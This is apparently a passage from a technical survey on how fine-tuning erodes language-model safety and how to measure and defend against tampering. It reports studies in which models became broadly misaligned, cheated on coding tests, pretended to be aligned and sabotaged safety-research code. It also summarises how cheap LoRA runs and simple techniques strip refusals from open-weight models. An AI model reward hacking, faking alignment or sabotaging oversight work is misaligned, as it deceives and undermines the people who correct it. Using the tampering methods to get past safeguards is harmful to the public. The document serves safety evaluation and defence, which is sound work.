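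### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause problems that have little to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should rule over humans. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did this in about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions and about 6 per cent on a broader set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

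In one control experiment, training on matching secure code had no such effect, so coding examples alone don't cause it. In another, the effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security course. The code was nearly identical with and without that request, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that the implied intent matters.

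Using a small adapter does not prevent emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that later researchers produced it across several model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 adapter. The same paper distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals, because a model can keep refusing harmful requests and still volunteer bad advice. A developer therefore needs to test the trained model with open-ended questions as well as harmful requests, and to compare it with a model trained on matched, harmless data.

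RL can also produce unsafe behaviour. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then used RL to train it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to be better aligned than it was. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts then fixed its behaviour in chat but not in many agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

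GRPO training could weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. If the model can pass a unit test by cheating, it may learn bad behaviour that extends beyond coding, so it is worth reading high-scoring rollouts early in a run.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

One explanation is that the model has already learned something like a badly behaved character from human writing. Such a character would offer insecure code without a warning, so training on examples of this strengthens the whole character. The persona-subspace paper tested this directly and found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the directions carry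 the behaviour, at least in that model.

A second explanation addresses why training would produce a general fault rather than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues found that "behave badly in general" is a more stable solution than "behave badly only in code" and reaches a lower loss, as summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for the narrow solution, but found no runs that fitted the data equally well and produced clearly better behaviour elsewhere. They also found that the model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards, which fits the idea of an existing character.

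These explanations are compatible, because the first describes what changes in the model and the second describes why that change is easier than the alternatives. Other researchers point to overlap between the features a model stores, or to particular kinds of pretraining document. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that differences in training setups make it hard to test the theories against each other.

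### Why refusals break so easily

Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits this finding to later work by Qi and colleagues. An answer that begins "I cannot" nearly always continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by making that opening likely and changing little else. Every refusal that Hahm and colleagues recorded from Llama 3.1 8B on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot".

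Harmless training examples almost never begin with a refusal, so they teach the model to start on the task at once. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured this effect in an unusual setting, where the researchers trained only a link that carried information from one model to another and left the receiver's weights unchanged. The receiver's probability of opening with a refusal token was 0.84 when ordinary text passed between the models, but 0.29 with a link trained on harmless tasks. When the researchers began the receiver's reply with a five-token refusal, harmful compliance fell from 31 per cent to zero.

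Guo and colleagues describe the same weakness as a routing problem, in which the model still recognises a harmful request but fine-tuning disturbs the late layers that turn recognition into refusal. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 97 per cent of the preference for refusing. This is limited evidence for their explanation, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next token. The ease with which refusals return is better evidence. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 60 to 2 per cent in one fine-tuned Llama model and from 86 to 35 per cent in another.

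Other explanations concern the weights. Kim and colleagues think of safe behaviour as a basin, a region of possible weights that large or erratic training steps can push the model out of. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting, like that of any skill the new data doesn't exercise. Some earlier researchers blamed a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo's team tested that idea by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Unsafe answers still reached 53 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for random examples, so conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

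Yong and Bach found that some reasoning models recognise a request as harmful and then reason their way into helping, for instance by assuming the user is a security professional. This accounted for 20 to 60 per cent of the unsafe answers. When asked directly, the models still labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the prompts as unsafe. Testing only whether a model can recognise harm would therefore miss this failure.

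### Mixing in safety examples

Adding refusals to the training data is the obvious remedy, but it only partly worked when Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 safety examples, the harmful rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and with 500 it fell to 19.7 per cent. Another 500 brought no further improvement, and the rate stayed well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning.

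Later results are more encouraging. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5 per cent of the data and the model answered about 95 per cent of toxic prompts safely. Yong and Bach used a similar proportion, adding 50 safety examples to a reasoning dataset of about 1,000. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests without losing its reasoning ability. In Qi's experiment, even 1,000 safety examples made up only about 2 per cent of the mix. The form of the examples may also matter, since Yong and Bach's included the reasoning that leads to a refusal.

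A sensible starting point is for safety examples to make up about 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and they should look like the rest of it. For an agent, they should include refusals of tasks as well as questions. The mix should also include harmless requests with alarming words, or the model may learn to refuse them, like version C in the table of invented numbers.

### Constraining the update

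Gentler training is the simplest constraint. Kim and colleagues reduced unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B after Dolly training from 16 to about 5 per cent by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings, with similar usefulness. They then kept a running average of the weights,

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

and used $\bar\theta$ as the finished model, which lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The average changes slowly and so stays closer to the original. These figures rely on searching for refusal phrases, which can miss a harmful answer that happens to contain an apology. Larger batches also helped, which is awkward for LoRA users because LoRA learns less well from them. A lower learning rate is easier to try.

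*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory that some trade-off between safety and capability is unavoidable. Most of the safety loss in careless runs could still be avoidable.

Safe LoRA edits the adapter after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between the released chat model and its base model, $V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$, which contains whatever post-training changed. For each layer they compute

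$$\Delta W' = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}\,\Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's update and $\lVert V \rVert_F$ measures the overall size of $V$. This favours the directions in which post-training moved the weights most. If $\Delta W'$ points in a very different direction from $\Delta W$, it takes the place of $\Delta W$ in that layer. The method needs no data or further training, only both sets of original weights. It altered about 11 per cent of the layers in Llama 2 7B and up to 35 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

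After Alpaca training, the edited Llama 2 model had an average harm rating of 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as Qi's team had measured for the untouched model. But the adapters had rank 8 and covered only two attention matrices per layer, so they probably changed the model less than an adapter on every layer would. The formula also changes the size of the update, usually shrinking it if post-training moved the weights only slightly, so some of the benefit may come from weakening the adapter in those layers rather than from changing its direction. A successor, *AsFT*, applies a similar constraint during training.

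### Screening the data

Removing harmful examples is worth doing, but it doesn't solve the problem, and generating harmless data from the start is safer. In Zong's experiment, the LoRA model trained on cleaned data still gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the original. In Dixit's, training on examples in which an agent sometimes harmed other programs raised leaking to 24.9 per cent, and deleting every harmful step only lowered it to 24.6. Examples that were harmless from the start gave 15.5 per cent. Something about how the first set was generated still affected the model after the deletions, though Dixit doesn't know what.

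Reddy's team screens examples by their effect on the model and not by their content. A small training step on example $z$ changes the loss on another answer $z'$ by roughly

$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z'),$$

where $g$ is the gradient for each. If $z'$ is an unsafe answer and the product is large and positive, training on $z$ makes the unsafe answer more likely, however innocent $z$ looks. The team scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 against a set of unsafe answers, which took an hour on eight H100 GPUs, and removed the worst-scoring 20 per cent.

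| Successful attacks after training | All of Tulu 3 | An AI judge removes 20% | Gradients remove 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge, which read each example and rated its content, barely helped. Gradient screening helped every model with little loss of ability, even though a single 0.6-billion-parameter model had done the scoring. The test prompts had suffixes optimised to defeat refusals, so the results are weaker evidence about plain requests. Even after gradient screening, these attacks succeeded at least 30 per cent of the time. The removed examples often contained failed tool runs or simple direct answers, but the team stresses that this pattern may not be the cause.

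### Repeating safety training afterwards

If the tests show a loss of safety behaviour, a short round of safety training can often undo it. In Guo's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General test scores mostly held up, although in one case a reading test score fell by 11 points. The checks for side effects measured only knowledge and comprehension, so they wouldn't show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

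Restoring safety is harder in reasoning models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training improved safety unevenly and often lowered maths and science scores. Using LoRA for the repair seems to reduce this loss of ability. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar safety on StrongREJECT at three model sizes, but LoRA kept nearly all of the reasoning ability that full fine-tuning lost. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also uses a LoRA adapter as a safety patch and reports little loss of general performance. A separate adapter is also easy to remove if it makes the model too cautious.

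Zong and colleagues found that their safety data worked whether they mixed it into the original training or used it in a later round. The later round also needed some ordinary examples to keep the model from refusing too much.

Developers can restore an agent's refusals without any training by supplying the opening words of its responses. Hahm and colleagues began every response from their Llama web agent with "I can't", and it refused all the harmful tasks in the test, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 22 to 10 per cent. They then had a model write and test better openings, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by 68 per cent on average and lowered performance on harmless ones by under 2 per cent. This only works if the developer controls the software that runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the opening out.

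## Measuring whether safety training survives deliberate tampering

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with one GPU and less than $200, as described in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Meta's original model refused 95 per cent of 783 harmful questions, while the modified copy refused 0.6 per cent. The copy's scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense each rose by a point, so the fine-tuning hadn't damaged it. It also answered nearly nine in ten of 103 questions about copyright, a subject the fine-tuning hadn't covered.

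The same method worked on Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Mixtral, an early MoE model. The researchers did not publish the modified weights, the training data or the exact method. They urged developers to test whether safety training survives such tampering before releasing a model.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that weakens its safety training, and tamper resistance is how well the safety behaviour survives. Anyone approving a release needs to know how much of that behaviour would be left after tampering, and what a malicious user could do with the model if none were left. Lermen and colleagues addressed only the first question, and they thought the models of the time could do only limited harm in any case.

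### TamperBench

For years, nearly every team measured tamper resistance with its own attacks, tests and scores, which made the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied one procedure to 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other five were versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

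The procedure covers nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmless data, to represent accidents, six train it on harmful data, and one alters its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For each model and each kind of tampering, the team made 40 attempts, using a search program to choose the settings. They kept the attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. They excluded attempts that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 per cent.

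Testers need many attempts because one failure is weak evidence that a model resists tampering. Suppose that 5 per cent of possible settings would remove a model's refusals. Five attempts with randomly chosen settings would include at least one success 23 per cent of the time, and forty attempts would do so 87 per cent of the time. A guided search should usually do better than random choice.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Their averages over the malicious kinds were only slightly lower, between 0.82 and 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to find the best method.

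LoRA was almost as damaging as full fine-tuning. When the training data was harmful, the average score across models was 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning, so an attacker doesn't need the memory that full fine-tuning requires. Each of the six kinds of harmful training averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. The strongest gave the highest score for only 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who tried only that one would have missed the worst case for the other seven. Altering internal activity did much less damage to models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

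Training on harmless data also raised the scores. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two accidental kinds of tampering averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious kinds. The team searched for the most damaging settings for the accidental kinds too, so 0.35 reflects a bad accident rather than a typical one.

Post-training made a small difference, but in opposite directions for Qwen3 and Llama. The post-trained Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, versus 0.84 for its base model, because it refused more often and gave poorer harmful answers. The post-trained Llama models scored higher than their base models, most clearly at 1 billion parameters, because they refused about as often after tampering but wrote better harmful answers.

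The score before tampering matters too. Mistral's post-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.90 after tampering, one of the highest scores in the study, but it had scored 0.64 before. Because its safety training was already weak, tampering had less of it to remove.

### The limit on lost ability

Without a limit on how much ability a model may lose, a tester can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score a little over 10 per cent. A model this damaged can still get a high StrongREJECT score by agreeing to a request and writing a page of confident detail, but it would be little help with anything difficult. Under the 10 per cent limit, Qwen3 8B has to keep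 an MMLU-Pro score of at least 53 per cent.

Raising the limit to 20 per cent produced higher harm scores, with especially large jumps for the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Chance also affects the results, because the team used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save time. A score of 59 per cent on that many questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, while the limit allows a fall of 5.9 points, so some attempts near the limit will be wrongly accepted or rejected.

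MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When scores on it fell by 10 per cent or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. A model could still keep its general knowledge while losing the skill an attacker wants.

Some misuse also needs little ability. A badly damaged model might still write threats or crude propaganda in bulk, so an assessor should report the worst case with and without the limit.

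### Lost refusals and dangerous ability

A StrongREJECT score can rise because a model refuses less or because its harmful answers get better. Once a model complies with nearly every request, only better answers can raise the score.

The score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so detailed laboratory instructions can earn a high rating even if they would fail in practice. Measuring dangerous ability therefore requires tasks with known results, such as finding a deliberate error in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer system.

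A good way to separate the two effects is to compare the released model, a second version with its refusals removed, and a third that has also had further training in the dangerous subject. The difference between the first two shows how much ability the refusals blocked, and the difference between the last two shows how much an attacker could add. OpenAI tested all three versions of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025.

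### OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the most harm that anyone could do with gpt-oss-120b. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would modify the model first. The OpenAI team assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars (5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent), but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best in-house training methods.

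Removing the refusals took little effort. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

For biology, the team trained the model further and compared it with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed o3 model and with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
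|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is seldom written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The long-answer test shows why refusals and ability need separate measurements. The released model scored zero because it refused every question. After training, it exceeded the experts' score of about 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web access, which the two scores alone do not show. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

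The released model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Other ways of improving performance added at most four points.

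Repeated attempts raised the model's success rate, but slowly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI internally rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. The comparison with o3 mattered so much because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High".

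### The limits of OpenAI's assessment

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's potential. Their training sets were fairly small, and their agents used simple software. They didn't try to restore the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that resemble the difficult steps of an attack. Some tests were also small, including a biology test with 52 questions, on which a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points.

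The comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open-weight models, because the team gave gpt-oss extra training and tools that the others didn't get.

Comparing a model only with what is already available can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each of ten releases scores three points above the best open-weight model before it, no single increase looks large, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

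METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to report how many failures came from refusals and how many from a lack of ability. Another was to recheck the test on errors in procedures, and an early version of that test did overestimate performance. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out all the urgent recommendations except a request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were.

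The review was also narrow. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions. METR also pointed out that the imagined attack left out the possibility that a well-funded biology company could retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

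### What newer open-weight models change

OpenAI's assessment was reassuring because gpt-oss lacked ability, not because its refusals would hold. Newer open-weight models are much more capable. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading closed models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders. With only one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

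K3 did less well at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. Within about two months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on the same benchmark, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

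Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and found that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result, but government evaluators have confirmed the rise in cyber ability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

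Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 also casts doubt on how far OpenAI's cybersecurity result applies to other models. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all of the improvement to more RL and synthetic training environments. Further training made a large difference to GLM, whereas it barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. Z.ai may have spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could. Still, an assessor can't assume that further training would add little to the dangerous abilities a model has at release.

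Some of these models rarely refuse dangerous tasks, even before tampering. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Tampering can't make a model more willing to do a task it already accepts, so the risk from those tasks depends on what the model can do.

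Blanco (2026), citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, reports in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights. That is some evidence against predictions that such a capable model would cause immediate catastrophe, but it's limited because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

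### Modified models in circulation

An attacker may not need to tamper with a model, because other people share modified copies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed in July 2026. The site's rules prohibit models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking, but similar models remained in November.

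The count of 6,500 is only a rough guide to the risk. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and the total may include several copies of one model in different formats. It doesn't show how many of the models work well or how capable they are. It also leaves out untagged models, private copies and models on other websites. Many users have harmless reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, such as security research or fiction.

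Once one skilled person removes a new release's refusals and publishes the result, anyone can download it. OpenAI imagined an expert attacker with a large budget, but a novice could use that expert's modified model for the cost of running it.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the careful evidence comes from small models, but Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger ones. After LoRA training on harmful data, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, versus 0.81 for Qwen3 8B, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, versus 0.83 for the 8B version. Under a second kind of tampering, Qwen3 32B reached 0.88, about the same as the smaller model's 0.89.

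Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters gave no useful protection in these tests. The larger models' higher scores don't necessarily mean that they are easier to tamper with, however. A model must comply with at least 93 per cent of requests to score 0.93, but a model that complies just as often could score 0.83 if its answers were poorer.

The evidence is thinner for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Stokel-Walker reports that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions. Vonk puts the cost of removing the restrictions at about $1,200, six times what Lermen and colleagues spent on a model less than a tenth the size.

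| Model | Total parameters | Tampering tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 undefended Llama, Qwen and Mistral models | 0.6 to 8 billion | Nine kinds, 40 attempts each | Worst case above 0.74 for every model |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Two kinds, 30 attempts each | StrongREJECT 0.86 and 0.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | One kind, 30 attempts | StrongREJECT 0.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | One method | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
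| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Removal of refusals, then training in two fields | Refusals near zero, abilities mostly below o3's |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Removal of safety restrictions | Complied with every harmful request in one set |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | None in the UK and US assessment | Attempted offensive tasks without any tampering |

No team has yet published a TamperBench-style search on a model with a trillion parameters or more. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, and it describes its results from prompting alone as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The UK and US institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and Moonshot's hosting of the model restricted which tests they could run.

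I still expect trillion-parameter models to lose their refusals. Their developers use broadly the same kinds of safety training, and several teams have trained adapters on models of this size for other purposes. At least one uploader already advertises an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is much harder to predict how much general ability such a model keeps, or how much dangerous ability further training could add. Finding out would require controlled tests of both.

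### What a pre-release assessment needs

The assessment should begin by assuming that someone will remove the model's refusals. Every undefended model in the table that researchers tampered with lost most of its refusals, so a high refusal rate before release is no reason to approve the weights. The decision should depend mainly on what the model could help someone do if it refused nothing. Refusals still matter for ordinary users and for companies that host the model, so the assessment should test them separately.

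Before seeing any results, the developer should write down which ones would stop the release. The criteria should include absolute limits on dangerous ability as well as comparisons with existing models, and outside reviewers should be able to read them. Otherwise the developer can explain away a bad score later, and reviewers have no way to check, which was METR's main remaining concern about OpenAI's process.

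The plan should describe several types of attacker. One might have a few hundred dollars and a single GPU. Another might have an expert team and a budget in the millions. A third might have no technical skill but download a copy that someone else has modified. The plan should also cover a legitimate company that improves the model's biology or hacking skills and publishes the result.

Testers need the exact weights that the developer intends to release, including the base model and any compressed versions. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which was reasonable for an early estimate, but a late change to post-training can affect refusals and ability. Testers also need to check their software. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 before relying on its setup, and found that leaving out the developer's recommended prompt lowered maths scores by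 5 to 10 per cent.

The tampering tests should cover several kinds of attack, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning where the budget allows, with a proper search over settings for each. The report should give the number of attempts, the model's score before tampering, the average and worst results after tampering, and the loss of general ability. If one attempt on a model like GLM-5.3 costs $1,200, the 360 attempts that TamperBench makes per model would cost about $430,000. That is a lot for a university but less than half of the smallest budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. A developer with a smaller budget can run the full search on a smaller model from the same family and then try the most damaging settings on the large one, as long as it reports how many attempts it made on the large model.

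Assessors should measure dangerous ability with the three-version comparison, using tasks whose results they can check. These should include long agent tasks with realistic tools and repeated attempts, because a test of single answers would miss most of what GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do. Human experts' scores on the same tasks help assessors judge how capable the model is in absolute terms. Any other open-weight models used for comparison should have their refusals removed and get the same tools, or assessors should state which side the difference favours. They should also give margins of error for tests with only a few dozen questions.

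Outside evaluators should get the weights early enough to tamper with the model themselves, and should be free to publish what they find. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety evaluation and hardening, but simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests. A delay like this is useful only if the developer can extend it or cancel the release when results are bad.

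The tampered models are dangerous, so testers should store them as securely as unreleased weights and delete them when they finish. Lermen's team and OpenAI published their results without releasing the modified models. Testers can likewise publish outcomes, costs and uncertainties while sharing their methods only with reviewers who need to check them.

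## Protecting models whose weights are public

A developer who expects someone to remove a model's refusals can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or train the model so that later tampering does less damage. The other protections work outside the weights, through the timing of the release, the rules of websites and training services, and the law. Filtering the training data has produced the most durable protection so far, but the best evidence covers only one subject area and comes from a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

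### Leaving dangerous biology out of pretraining

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of these models, they first removed text about subjects that could help someone develop a biological weapon.

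The filter had two stages. First, a keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then separated the flagged documents into risky material and ordinary biology, using less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining set.

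The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, so it becomes a smaller share of the total training computation as models grow. For a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters, the same classifier would add about 0.2 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to such weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the answer options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

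The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that uses LoRA adapters to disrupt a model's internal activity on harmful prompts.

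Tampering works poorly here because the attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering something it already knows. If the removed documents were of average length, the strictest filter took out about 47 billion tokens, and the attackers put back less than 1 per cent of them. But much of the removed text was harmless biology, so an attacker wouldn't need to restore all of it. The tampering also took only 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $680 even at Fireworks' price for a newer GPU. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, by contrast, assumed a budget of at least a million dollars.

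Filtered models still answered questions about dangerous topics well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so an agent with web search could look up some of what filtering kept it from learning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model's help. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences held up in every test.

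Adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training data gave no clear benefit. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they still learned from the false documents what a plausible answer looks like.

### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking on a far larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of kinds of task. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security tasks in the RL mix and security material in the data for mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general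 coding tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its in-house test, an agent tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software and has three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
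| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

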